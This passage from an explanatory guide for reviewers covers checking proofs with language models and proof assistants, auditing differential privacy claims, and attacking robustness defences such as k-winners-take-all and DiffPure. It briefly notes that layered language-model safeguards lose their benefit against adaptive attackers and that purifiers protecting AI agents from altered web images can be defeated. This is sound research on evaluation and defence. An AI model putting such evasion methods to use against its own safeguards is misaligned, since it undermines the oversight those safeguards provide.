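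In one case, the checker flagged a step in the proof of a theorem about neural networks for graphs. The theorem was that different graphs always produce different outputs, and the flagged step was the assumption that two graphs with the same output must have the same end points. According to the checker, the output depends only on the collection of values at those points, so different points with the same values would give the same output. A human reviewer could easily miss this because the step reads smoothly.

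Detection rates are lower for errors that undermine a paper's main claims. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) used language models to insert such errors into papers accepted at ICML, another leading conference, and filtered out the obvious ones, which left 713 paper-error pairs. They asked five models to list the passages most likely to contain the error. GPT-5 did best, but the top three passages it listed included the error in only 19.2% of cases, and the top ten in 39.1%. GPT-5 had also inserted some of the errors, which might have affected its score, though the researchers tried to correct for such effects in the overall ranking.

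False alarms take up a reviewer's time. At GPT-5's rates, someone who checks the top ten guesses for every paper would read about 26 passages for each inserted error found. Checking only the top three would reduce that to about 16, but the reviewer would find half as many errors. If each passage takes ten minutes, finding one error takes about four hours with ten guesses and about two and a half with three. Some of the other passages may contain real mistakes that were already in the paper, so that time may not all be wasted. A false alarm that nobody checks is worse, because it could lead to the rejection of a correct paper.

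Inserted errors may also differ from the ones people make. Withdrawn papers would be a more natural test, but Xi and colleagues note that authors often explain a withdrawal vaguely, without identifying the exact error. Both studies tested models from 2025, and newer models are much better at mathematics, so the detection rates are probably out of date. But a checker that finds 60% of errors misses the other 40%, and newer models will probably miss some too, so a report of no errors does not show that a proof is correct.

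Xi and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models found few flaws when asked to review a whole paper and did better when told to look for errors. A more specific question probably helps further, such as asking for the largest ℓ1 distance between two vectors of ℓ2 length C. The most useful answer is a counterexample with numbers, such as the two questions that refute the sparse vector variant, because a reviewer can check it in a few minutes. A paragraph explaining why a step "may not hold" could take hours to settle.

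### What a proof assistant checks

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. In Lean, one of the most popular, the author writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof as code. A small core program, called the kernel, accepts the proof only if each step follows from the rules of logic and from earlier results. The kernel applies the same check whether a person or a language model wrote the proof, and however convincing the proof sounds.

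In the programming language Dafny, the programmer writes ordinary code and states what must be true before and after each part runs. Dafny turns these statements into logical formulas and passes them to an automatic solver. If the solver cannot prove one of them, the programmer has to add intermediate steps or fix the code.

Both tools check that a proof establishes its specification, which is the exact formal statement of the result. They do not check that the specification means what people think it means. For example, Lean would accept a proof of this true statement: "For every function whose ℓ1 sensitivity is at most 2C, adding Laplace noise of scale 2C/ε satisfies differential privacy with parameter ε." But the statement doesn't apply to ADePT, whose function has a larger sensitivity. Lean would have caught the error only if someone had also tried to prove in Lean that ADePT's function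 has a sensitivity of at most 2C.

A reader therefore still has to examine the definitions and the final theorem, though not the proof. For a privacy claim, this means checking which datasets count as neighbours, whether the inequality covers every pair of neighbours and every set of outputs, and what values ε and δ can take. If the theorem allows δ = 1, every algorithm satisfies it, so it guarantees no privacy. The reader should also look for unproved assumptions, because Lean lets an author leave a gap in a proof and fill it in later. Lean can list the assumptions that a theorem depends on.

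*Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (2024) describes SampCert, a library of Lean proofs about differential privacy. It focuses on samplers, the programs that generate random noise. Ordinary samplers use rounded decimal numbers, so their output only approximates the distribution in the privacy theorem, and the difference can leak information. SampCert's samplers produce whole numbers instead. The library proves that their output follows the discrete Laplace or discrete Gaussian distribution exactly, and that adding this noise to a query's answer satisfies differential privacy.

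The proofs assume perfectly random bits and require the user to supply an upper bound on the query's sensitivity. Inside Lean, the user has to prove that bound, so an error like ADePT's would stop the proof. But someone who runs the sampler from another program can enter any number, and if it is too small, even a correct sampler adds too little noise. A verified robustness certifier has a similar gap if its proof uses exact numbers but the program people run uses approximate ones.

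Until recently, the amount of work required was a good reason not to ask for proofs of this kind. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes a project in which Anthropic's model Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, some of which had bugs that Claude had to fix first. The comparison with seL4 is loose because the projects proved different things, but it suggests that proving a limited property no longer requires a team of specialists working for years.

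Mathematics has seen a similar change. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups takes up about 15,000 pages. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, October 2026) reports that dozens of AI agents directed by the company's staff produced a computer-checked version in 24 days. The work exposed errors, most of them minor, in published arguments that experts had relied on for decades. Conference papers written to a deadline probably contain at least as many errors per page.

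It now seems reasonable for a reviewer to ask for a machine-checked proof of at least the step a guarantee depends on, such as the sensitivity bound. Someone writing a ten-page privacy paper could probably produce one with the help of a language model. The reviewer can then concentrate on the specification instead of the proof. The specification is much shorter but needs careful reading. One result from Anthropic's project is that test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error. The full statement covers only single-threaded programs and inputs up to a set size. Someone who plans to use the library in a larger program, or with longer inputs, would need a different theorem.

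## Test a privacy guarantee by experiment

Even a machine-checked proof does not show whether the program people run adds the right amount of noise. A privacy audit tests the program itself. If the audit's lower bound on ε is higher than the ε in the paper, the guarantee is false for that program.

### The standard procedure

A typical audit has five steps:

1. Choose two neighbouring datasets. These are usually an ordinary training set and the same set with one unusual record, known as a canary, added to it.
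2. Choose an attack that examines a trained model and guesses whether the canary was in its data. A simple attack answers "present" if the model's loss on the canary is below a threshold.
3. Use trial runs to find a canary and a threshold that work well, then discard those runs.
4. Train many new models on each dataset, and count the true and false positives.
5. Put confidence limits on both rates and calculate ε from the cautious end of each.

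An auditor who tries 25 canaries and keeps the best one has probably picked it partly by luck. The auditor can remove this selection bias by discarding the trial runs and testing the chosen canary on newly trained models.

If L is the lower limit on the true positive rate and U is the upper limit on the false positive rate, then

ε ≥ ln((L − δ) / U)

The limits keep a single guess from making the estimate of ε infinite. Suppose an attack flags one model trained with the canary and none trained without it. The raw false positive rate is zero, so the raw estimate of ε is infinite. Most auditors use the Clopper–Pearson method, which finds the range of true rates that could plausibly have produced the observed count. It requires independent trials, so the standard audit trains a separate model for each guess.

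### Backpropagation clipping

The system with the claimed ε of 0.21 implemented backpropagation clipping, which Timothy Stevens and colleagues proposed in 2022. Two of those colleagues, Joseph Near and David Darais, later co-wrote the NIST guidelines on evaluating such guarantees, so even experienced researchers can make this mistake. The system reached 98.9% accuracy on MNIST, and Tramèr and colleagues write that it beat the previous best result by a factor of 30.

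DP-SGD limits each record's whole gradient, while backpropagation clipping limits each layer's input to length C₁ and the error signal coming back through the layer to length C₂. One record's contribution to the layer's gradient then has a length of at most C₁ × C₂, and the program adds noise in proportion to that bound.

For the canary, Tramèr and colleagues took an MNIST test image, gave it the wrong label and put a checkerboard pattern in the corner. They tried the first 25 test images, training 1,000 models with each and another 1,000 with none. They then used 2,000 models to choose a loss threshold of 2.64. After discarding all of these, they trained 100,000 new models on each dataset:

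| | Trained with the canary | Trained without it |
|---|---|---|
| Models flagged as "present" | 4,922 | 174 |
| Confidence limit | At least 4,491 | At most 274 |

With δ = 0.00001, the lower bound is

ln((0.04491 − 0.00001) / 0.00274) = ln 16.4 ≈ 2.8

The probability of getting limits this wrong by chance is less than one in ten billion. If ε were 0.21, an attack with 174 false positives would produce at most about 216 true positives on average.

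Tramèr and colleagues say that 1,000 models, far fewer than they trained, would have been enough to refute the claim with 99% confidence, and that training them would take about 8 hours on one graphics processor. The 1,000 figure is easy to check. At the same rates, 500 models per dataset would give about 25 true positives and one false positive. The lower limit on the true positive rate would be roughly 2.8% and the upper limit on the false positive rate roughly 1.5%, so ε would be at least 0.6. The 8 hours don't include the search for a canary, which used 26,000 models, but a less thorough search might have worked too.

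### Dividing by the batch size twice

The program processed 4,096 images at a time and averaged their losses, which divided each image's error signal by 4,096. It then limited this reduced signal to length C₂, so one image could still contribute up to C₁ × C₂ to the layer's gradient. But the code divided the sensitivity by 4,096, as if the averaging came after the limit, so the noise was 4,096 times too small.

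With noise that small, the proof no longer gives a useful upper bound on ε. The true value is probably well above 2.8, since that lower bound comes from only one canary and one simple attack.

Stevens and colleagues acknowledged the error and began increasing the noise to match the theory. Tramèr and colleagues found that the correct amount of noise significantly reduced accuracy. They also knew of two earlier privacy projects with very similar mistakes.

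A check that needs much less computation would have caught this error. If adding one record can change the total gradient by at most s, then a batch of B records can produce a gradient of length at most B × s, because a sum of vectors is never longer than their lengths added together (the triangle inequality). In this program, C₁ was 1 and C₂ was 0.01, so the code's value of s was 0.01/4,096, and no layer's gradient should have been longer than 0.01. Tramèr and colleagues found gradients that exceeded this limit. With the correct s of 0.01, the limit is about 41, and the program passes the check.

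The check needs only one ordinary training run. Failing it proves that the stated sensitivity is wrong, but passing it is weak evidence that the sensitivity is right, since 41 is a very loose limit.

### The choice of what to measure

The obvious measurement for a model is its loss on the canary. Other systems publish more complicated outputs, so the auditor has to choose which feature to measure.

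In *Practical Auditing of Differentially Private Graph Release Mechanisms*, D'Silva, Nepal and Kanhere (2026) audited PrivDPR, which takes a network, such as the connections between users of a website, and publishes a synthetic one in its place. Its stated guarantee is ε = 0.1, where neighbouring networks may differ in all the connections of one member. This guarantee drew their attention because PrivDPR was unusually accurate for such strong privacy. Backpropagation clipping had also been unusually accurate, and reviewers might reasonably use unusual accuracy to choose which papers to audit.

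The experiment began with a network in which one hub connects to every other member. Removing the hub's connections leaves an empty network. PrivDPR consistently produced an empty network from the empty one and a network with connections from the hub network, so its output reveals which network it was given.

Real networks are rarely empty, so D'Silva and colleagues built four harder pairs and took two more from real social networks. They used 200 trial runs to choose each threshold and 200 new runs to test it. The number of connections in the output exposed a violation in all six pairs, but other measurements sometimes missed it:

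| Pair | Change in the input | Measurement that found the violation | Measurement that missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic network with 1,998 members | 3.8% of connections removed | Number of connections | Highest PageRank, a score for how central a member is |
| Anybeat, a social network about music | 13% of connections removed | Number of connections | Most connections held by one member |

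In the Anybeat input, removing the best-connected member's links cut the highest number of connections from 8,705 to 2,719, a much larger relative change than in the total number of connections. Surprisingly, the difference was not clear enough in PrivDPR's output for the audit to detect it. An auditor who chose a measurement by looking at the inputs could easily have picked the wrong one and reported that PrivDPR passed.

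Trying several measurements therefore makes sense, but each one adds a chance of a false alarm. D'Silva and colleagues' 99% confidence applies to each test separately. With 20 independent tests, the chance of wrongly flagging a sound algorithm at least once could be as high as 18%. To reduce this risk, the auditor can choose a single measurement during the trial runs or require a higher confidence level for each test. Six violations in six pairs are unlikely to all be false alarms.

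### PATE-GAN and its six implementations

PATE-GAN, published in 2019, produces synthetic data tables. It splits the private records into separate groups and trains a "teacher" network on each group to distinguish real records from artificial ones. The teachers vote on artificial records, and the program adds noise to their votes. A "student" network learns from the noisy votes, and the generator learns only from the student. One person's record affects only one teacher, so it should have little influence on the result.

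In *The Elusive Pursuit of Reproducing PATE-GAN*, Ganev, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) audited six public implementations of the algorithm, three of them from members of the original team. They trained 24,000 models with a claimed ε of 1 and gave the attacker only the synthetic data. All six leaked more than that ε allows, on both an ordinary medical dataset and one designed to be difficult.

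They then read the code and found 19 privacy violations. Two implementations had no teachers. In another, an indexing error gave every teacher the same group of records. One used `^` to raise a number to a power, but `^` isn't Python's exponent operator.

Two implementations, borealis and smartnoise, followed the PATE-GAN paper most closely. Both had an error in the code that tracks privacy loss, but it erred on the safe side by overestimating the loss. They still leaked far more than their guarantees allowed. Ganev and colleagues suggest that the cause may be a difference between PATE-GAN's privacy analysis and that of PATE, the earlier method it is based on, in which case the guarantee would fail even in an implementation without bugs.

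The audit also casts doubt on the original paper's reported accuracy. On a dataset of credit card transactions, the paper reported a score of 0.87, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. When Ganev and colleagues ran the original team's first public code, it scored 0.50 without the true proportions of each label and 0.88 with them. Those proportions come from the private data, and the privacy calculation doesn't account for them.

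Ganev and colleagues reported the problems in June 2024. By February 2025 nobody had fixed any of them, although two of the affected libraries each had more than 4,500 downloads a month. A reviewer who finds a violation should therefore not assume that telling the authors will protect users.

### Auditing with a single training run

Nobody can train a large language model 1,000 times to audit it. In 2023 Thomas Steinke, Milad Nasr and Matthew Jagielski introduced a method that needs only one training run. The auditor prepares many canaries and flips a coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data. After training the model, the auditor guesses which canaries were included, and may skip the uncertain ones.

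If the algorithm satisfies differential privacy with parameter ε and δ = 0, each of the attacker's guesses is correct with probability at most p = exp(ε) / (1 + exp(ε)).

The guesses all come from the same model, so they are not independent. Steinke and colleagues proved that the audit can still treat the number of correct guesses like the number of heads from coins that land heads with probability p. If the auditor makes r guesses and gets v right, the audit rejects any ε for which the chance of v or more heads from r such coins is below 5%.

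The method is valid, but it can miss enormous leaks. Keinan and colleagues show this with three algorithms that have no finite ε:

- One publishes a single record, chosen at random. That person has no privacy, but an auditor with 1,000 canaries learns about only one of them, and one correct guess proves nothing.
- Another publishes the whole dataset 1% of the time and nothing otherwise. An auditor who runs it once will probably see nothing, and the best possible average accuracy is 50.5%.
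- The last takes a list of zeros and ones and publishes whether the number of ones is odd or even. Someone who knows every entry but one can work out the missing entry. The auditor is guessing all the entries at once, so the answer is no help.

Differential privacy assumes an attacker who knows every other record. In a one-run audit, the coin flips hide the other canaries from the attacker, so the canaries' effects on the model interfere with each other. Keinan and colleagues tested DP-SGD with ε = 2 and an attacker who could see the model after every step. With the usual arrangement of canaries, the average lower bound on ε was 0.49. Letting eight canaries share each parameter raised it to 0.62, because having more canaries gave the auditor more confident guesses. Adding many more canaries made the results worse.

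Keinan and colleagues also propose revealing the right answer after each guess, so the auditor can use it for the next one. This reduces the interference, and it gave higher bounds in a simplified version of DP-SGD.

Other researchers have improved the step that turns guesses into a bound. Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run*, take into account that auditors release only their most confident guesses. Their lower bounds come close to the proved upper bounds for several standard algorithms. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) reports that one-run audits of DP-SGD are tighter when they directly use the underlying, approximately Gaussian distribution instead of first turning the attack's results into yes-or-no guesses. It conjectures that this Gaussian behaviour is central to the accuracy of such audits, so a reviewer should ask whether the algorithm under test shows it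 too.

Better statistics can't improve a privacy audit if its attack extracts no information. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2025) reports that one-run audits are still largely ineffective at finding bugs in complex systems. However, Xiang, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission*, caught a faulty implementation with a method that works for single runs.

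### An algorithm with no noise that passed

Algorithmist is an AI research agent that designs algorithms, proves results about them and writes the code. *Early Discoveries of Algorithm II* (Kulkarni, 2026) describes how the agent designed a private method for extracting common phrases from people's text. The agent audited its own code using 200 canaries (planted test records) per run. Over three runs at each claimed ε, it got 161 of 300 guesses right for ε = 1, and 160 for both ε = 4 and ε = 8. The code passed the audit at all three values of ε.

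The agent then tested a deliberately broken version that added no noise. This time all 100 guesses were right, but the audit still did not reject the claim of ε = 4. With that ε, each guess may be right with a probability of

p = exp(4) / (1 + exp(4)) ≈ 54.6 / 55.6 ≈ 0.982

and the probability of 100 correct guesses in a row is

0.982¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.16

The reported value is 0.168 because the calculation also allows for δ. Rejecting the claim required a value below 0.05. Even a perfect score on 100 guesses was therefore consistent with ε = 4, so the code could not have failed the audit. For a claim of ε = 1, p is about 0.73, and a perfect score would have had a probability of less than one in a trillion.

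An auditor can calculate this limit in advance. The table shows the smallest experiment in which a perfect attack could refute a claim with 95% confidence, leaving δ aside:

| Claimed ε | Standard audit: models trained on each dataset | One-run audit: guesses, all correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 10 |
| 4 | 204 | 166 |
| 8 | About 11,000 | About 8,900 |

Real attacks make mistakes, so testing a guarantee with one takes more models than a perfect attack would need. The number of models grows roughly in proportion to exp(ε), so the weak guarantees that papers often offer, which have a large ε, take a lot of computation to test. A measured ε may therefore reflect the size of the experiment. For example, Ganev and colleagues tested each implementation with 400 models per dataset, so even a perfect attack could not have shown an ε above about 4.7.

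The phrase extractor's audit had a second problem, which the table would not have shown. Each person added only about 0.1 to a phrase's score, and a phrase needed a score of about 13 to be published. With noise, the attack was right about 53% of the time, which is not clearly better than chance. With more guesses, the audit could have caught the version without noise, but perhaps not one with half the correct noise.

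In its write-up, the agent describes the audit as weak evidence and recommends 2,000 or more canaries, or access to the scores before the program applies the threshold. A reader who saw only the three passes could not have known that the evidence was weak.

A pass should count as evidence only after the audit has caught a deliberately broken version. The audit should test that version against the same claimed ε, with the same attack and the same number of runs or guesses. Removing all the noise is the easiest test. Cutting the noise to a half or a tenth better shows how small a fault the audit can detect.

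Even then, a faulty algorithm can pass the audit. The confidence level limits the risk of rejecting a sound algorithm, not the risk of passing a faulty one. Annamalai and colleagues therefore claim too much when they write that if an auditor fails to refute a claim, users "can be assured that the implementation satisfies the DP guarantees" at some level of confidence.

### What to request at three budgets

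With a few minutes of computing, authors can run the triangle inequality check during normal training and report the longest gradient next to the limit. They can also run the program on two neighbouring datasets, record the values just before it adds noise, and compare the distance between them with the stated sensitivity. This comparison needs no attack and very few runs, because the program has not yet added the noise that would hide the difference. It would probably have caught the fault in backpropagation clipping. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) describes a tool that makes this comparison and reports violations in widely used privacy libraries. In one program, a particular setting reduced the noise to zero.

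A standard audit on a small dataset takes about a day on one graphics processor, with 500 models for each of the two datasets and another 1,000 for a version with too little noise. If the paper claims ε = 8, the authors can run the same code with ε set to 1, because a wrong sensitivity usually affects every setting and is much easier to detect when the claim is strong. If a model takes too much compute to train repeatedly, the reviewer can ask for a one-run audit with several thousand canaries, along with its result on a broken version.

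An audit that takes several hundred hours of computing makes sense for code that hospitals or government agencies will rely on. Tramèr and colleagues used about 400 processor-hours. Ideally, someone other than the authors should lead the audit. It should cover several values of ε and several canaries and measurements, including some designed for the algorithm's weak points. The report should give the highest ε that the experiment could have shown and the smallest planted fault that it caught. If the audit finds a violation, the auditors should spend part of their time reading the code, because PATE-GAN's users need to know whether to wait for a bug fix or stop using the method.

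## Test a robustness claim with an attack built for the defence

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a classifier give the wrong label. Papers that propose a defence usually report its robust accuracy, the share of test images the classifier still labels correctly under attack. A single counterexample would disprove a certificate, but it doesn't disprove an empirical figure like this one. To do that, the reviewer needs an attack that stays within the paper's threat model and substantially lowers the figure.

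Empirical robustness claims have a poor record. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, and broke six completely and one partly. By 2020, nearly all new defences came with an adaptive attack, meaning one built for the defence, up from a third in 2018. Tramèr and colleagues still broke all thirteen defences they chose, using only well-known tools and simpler attacks than those in the original papers. Language-model safeguards can fail in the same way. In *TriShieldRAG*, Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that a layered defence lost its benefit against an attacker who had adapted to it.

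Adversarial training was one of the two defences that withstood the 2018 attacks. Developers generate adversarial examples during training and teach the model to label them correctly. A model trained this way kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack.

### How a defence can hide its gradients

Most attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's loss. The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the step

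xᵢ₊₁ = Proj(xᵢ + α · sign(∇L(xᵢ, y)))

where xᵢ is the image after i steps, y is the true label, L is the loss and α is the step size. Proj moves the image back inside the allowed limit if the step went too far. The usual limit on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, meaning that each pixel value may change by up to 8 of its 255 brightness levels.

Gradient masking occurs when a defence makes the gradient useless without removing the adversarial examples. Suppose a developer rounds a classifier's output scores very finely. The scores then change in tiny jumps, and the gradient between jumps is zero. PGD has no direction to follow, so it fails. But the classifier gives almost every image the same label as before, and the old adversarial examples still fool it. An attacker can find them by removing the rounding or by comparing the scores of nearby images.

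Masking can also be accidental. One of the thirteen defences computed log(exp(y)) at the end, which equals y mathematically but produced unstable gradients in code. Removing that step broke the defence.

Randomness causes a similar problem, because the gradient differs each time the defence runs. Attackers therefore average the gradient over many runs. If part of a defence has no usable gradient, they can calculate its output normally but substitute a simpler function when calculating the gradient.

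### k-winners-take-all and a theorem about jumps

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, hid gradients on purpose. Each layer of their network keeps its k largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values are kept, which makes the output jump.

Their theorem concerns a single layer with random weights, m inputs and l outputs, which keeps a fraction γ of its values. If l is at least of order

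(m / γβ) · log(m / γβ)

then, with probability close to 1, any input whose squared relative distance from x is at least β changes the set of surviving values. (The distance ignores changes that only make the whole input brighter or darker.) In a wide enough layer, jumps are therefore everywhere.

The theorem does not cover labels. Xiao and colleagues argued that with so many jumps, gradients cannot guide an attacker's search. Even if that were true, the adversarial examples would still exist, as the researchers acknowledge when they describe their aim as a network whose adversarial examples are "evasive rather than eliminated". The jumps make the network robust only if nobody can search without a reliable gradient at each point, which the paper does not prove.

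The theorem may not apply to the networks in the experiments. For CIFAR-10-sized images, changes of 8/255 and γ = 0.1, the formula requires a width of roughly 150 million times an unstated constant. The widest layers in networks of this type have about 65,000 outputs. But the jumps do occur in practice. Tramèr and colleagues saw the loss jump between plateaus when they changed an image by less than 0.1%.

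They got around the jumps by estimating the overall slope at each of 100 steps, averaging over 20,000 randomly altered copies of the image each time. Robust accuracy fell from 13.1% to 0% for the ordinarily trained network, and from 50.0% to 0.16% for the adversarially trained one.

The second result is worse than it looks, because adversarial training without k-winners-take-all reached 43.6% in Xiao and colleagues' own tests. Adding the defence therefore appears to have removed nearly all of that protection. Adversarial training needs an attack that finds good examples to learn from, and the jumps probably kept the attack from finding them.

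### DiffPure and a theorem about noise

A diffusion model generates images by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) proposes DiffPure, a defence that adds some noise to each incoming image, removes it with a diffusion model, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The added noise is meant to drown out the attacker's changes so that the diffusion model restores only the natural picture.

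Let pₜ be the distribution of clean images after adding noise for time t, and qₜ the same for adversarial images. The first theorem in the paper is

d/dt KL(pₜ ‖ qₜ) ≤ 0

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how different two distributions are. The two distributions get closer as the noise increases, and Nie and colleagues took this to imply that the attacker's changes will be "washed out".

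But the theorem is true of almost any two distributions. Adding noise also makes photographs of cats more like photographs of dogs. The theorem doesn't show how close the distributions get, what happens to an individual image, or whether the classifier labels the result correctly.

A rough calculation shows how much of an attack can remain at the noise level used on CIFAR-10. If an attacker changes every pixel value by the full 8/255, each change is less than a fifth of the noise's standard deviation. But random noise mostly cancels out across an image's 3,072 pixel values, while the attacker's changes follow one pattern. Someone who knew the pattern and added up the evidence would find it about ten standard deviations above the noise. The diffusion model and the classifier are not given the pattern, but the attacker can choose one that they respond to.

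A second theorem does concern individual images. It bounds the distance between the purified image and the clean one by the size of the attacker's change plus two non-negative terms. The bound is never smaller than that change, so it cannot show that purification brings an image closer to the clean version.

Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, measured the distance and found that purification increased it from 1.08 to 3.64 on average. The distribution of purified images did move closer to that of clean images, but this closeness did not reliably predict robustness. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) also reports that purification rarely restores the original image.

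DiffPure can still help, because a classifier can correctly label an image that has moved further from the original. Liu and Wei held the random noise fixed and found that purification shrank a cluster of similar images from a radius of about 1.0 to 0.24. They attribute the genuine part of DiffPure's robustness to this compression, which leaves smaller differences between the classifier's inputs. The theorems in the original paper do not establish this compression.

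### How DiffPure's accuracy fell

Nie and colleagues designed an adaptive attack and reported a robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10, compared with 65.24% for the best adversarially trained network of the same architecture without extra data. Calculating gradients through every step of a diffusion model takes a lot of memory, so they used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradients by solving a second equation. The method is exact in theory, but the numerical solution is approximate.

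In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), Lee and Kim ran PGD against DiffPure with two types of gradient. Robust accuracy was 74.38% with the adjoint method, but 46.84% when they calculated gradients directly through a shortened version of the purification process. In other re-evaluations, *DiffAttack* (2023) found 46.88%, *ADBM* (2024) found 45.83%, and *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) found 55.96%. Most of these figures put DiffPure about 18 percentage points behind adversarial training, when it had been about 5 points ahead.

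In the original paper, removing the noise from the second half of the process lowered robust accuracy from 70.64% to 39.86% and slightly raised accuracy on clean images. Nie and colleagues suggested that randomness makes the defence stronger. A reviewer could also have suspected that randomness was weakening their attack, and asked for a better one.

When a defence is random, its robustness also depends on how many tries the attacker gets. Suppose an adversarial image has a 20% chance of fooling the classifier each time DiffPure processes it. A single test will probably count the image as a success for the defence, but an attacker who submits it ten times has an 89% chance of getting through at least once. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) counted an attack as successful if any of several purifications failed, and robust accuracy fell below 17.19%. This is the right measure for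 a spam filter that allows unlimited attempts, but it is too strict for a system that blocks people after one failed attempt.

The critics' theorems need checking too. In Kassis and colleagues' theorem, the attacker optimises the diffusion model's parameters, although the actual weights never change. Their experiments are better evidence. *ADBM* proposes an improved purifier and proves that it can perfectly remove an attacker's changes if its training loss reaches zero, but that condition assumes most of the conclusion.

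### Signs of a weak evaluation

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists several results that should be impossible if an attack is working properly. The table includes four of them and two problems from the cases above.

| Sign | Why it is suspicious | Sanity test |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy stays high as the allowed change grows | A larger limit includes every smaller change | Raise the limit to 128/255, which lets an attacker turn every image the same grey. CIFAR-10 accuracy should be 10% or less |
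| One-step attacks beat iterative ones | An iterative attack can take the same first step and then improve on it | Run both on the same images, with smaller steps and several random starts |
| Attacks without gradients beat attacks with them | The second attacker has more information | Run an attack that uses only the output scores, with many queries |
| Random changes succeed where the attack failed | A directed search should beat luck | Try 100,000 random changes on each image that survived |
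| The attack stops after a few dozen steps | It may not have finished | Use ten times as many steps and check that accuracy has levelled off |
| A random defence gets one test per image | One lucky run can hide a likely failure | Average gradients over more runs, then test each final image many times |

The k-winners-take-all paper used only 20 to 40 steps in its attacks and did not plot accuracy against the size of the change to the input. It also tested transfer attacks, which use adversarial examples from one network against another. Tramèr and colleagues note that such attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they are a poor substitute for attacking the defence directly.

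A defence can pass all of these tests and still hide its gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had started to treat the 2018 list as proof that a defence was sound. The list can show that an attack is broken, but not that the attack is as strong as possible.

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) is a good example of what to report. It tests purifiers that protect AI agents from altered images on web pages. Running the attack longer lowered accuracy by 2.5 percentage points for one purifier and 15 for another, so the second purifier's original score was probably too high. When the limit on image changes rose to 128/255, accuracy fell to 30% and 35%. The fall is reassuring, but these accuracies are still high for such a large limit, which suggests that the attack could be improved.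 The first check used only 20 pages and the second only 10, so the figures are imprecise.

These tests are practical for most image classifiers. *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reports an attack that took two and a half hours, from first looking at the code to breaking the defence, and describes that as fairly typical. Reviewers can reasonably expect authors to spend at least a few days attacking their own defence.

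### Planting weaknesses during training

In November 2026, Jung and Szyller proposed a robustness test that borrows the idea of canaries from privacy audits. The auditor picks training images that a reference model finds easy to confuse, using the score

s(x) = m(x) − ε · ‖∇m(x)‖₁

Here m(x) is the model's lead for the correct label over the runner-up, and ε is the most that each pixel may change. The second term estimates how much of that lead an attacker could remove. The auditor relabels the lowest-scoring images with the runner-up label, trains the defended model on them, and checks which wrong labels it has learned. An attack then tries to restore the correct label by changing the image within the limit.

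When canaries made up 1% of CIFAR-10's training images, the attack restored the correct label for 91.10% of the canaries that an adversarially trained model had learned. The ordinary attack success rate on the same model was 36.82%. The model's standard robust accuracy barely changed, so that figure alone would not have revealed the planted weaknesses.

The gap between 91.10% and 36.82% probably overstates the danger to ordinary images. A canary is mislabelled and may be surrounded by similar images with correct labels, so pushing the model back to the right answer should be easier than pushing it towards a wrong one. The auditor also chose these images because they were easy to confuse.

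Canaries, which are deliberately planted weaknesses, may be more useful for testing the attack than the defence. If an attack can't find planted weaknesses, its failure to find others is weak evidence that the defence is robust. A privacy audit can be tested similarly by running it on a program with too little noise. Passing such a test is only a minimum standard, because a real weakness may be harder to find than a planted one.

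The method also works on certified defences, where the auditor looks for a counterexample inside a canary's certified radius. A small certified radius alone does not violate the guarantee.

### What certificates mean for security

Cullen and colleagues argue that today's certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". A certificate can accompany a wrong label, and they point out that an attacker who sees the certificates learns where adversarial examples cannot be and can search elsewhere. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. They add that the usual certificates are unlikely to cover changes such as rotating an image.

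Defenders of certificates have a good answer to part of this criticism. Suppose an attacker can change an image by at most ε, and the image the classifier receives has a certified radius of at least ε. The original image must lie within that radius, so the classifier would have given it the same label. The label may be wrong, but the attacker did not cause the error. Cullen and colleagues accept that an attacker who stays within the limit cannot change the prediction.

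Certificates also give a lower bound on test-set accuracy under every attack of size up to ε, which no empirical evaluation can do. The bound is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. Seeing the certificates may help an attacker search outside the radius, but no counterexample exists inside it if the certificate is valid and the software has no bugs.

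The stronger objection is that certified radii are small. For randomised smoothing, the radius is

r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where σ is the amount of noise, p₁ and p₂ are cautious estimates of the top two labels' vote shares, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.25 and a vote of 99.9% to 0.1%, r is about 0.77. Changing every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it a distance of 1.74, so even this nearly unanimous vote doesn't cover the standard attack. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes the radii from randomised smoothing as typically smaller than changes that people cannot see. It adds that adversarial training still holds up in tests but scales poorly to large models and does not protect against other kinds of change.

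The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether real attackers will stay within the limit. A paper that claims security should explain what would keep them there, and report its certified accuracy at a radius that matters in that setting.

### Automating the attack

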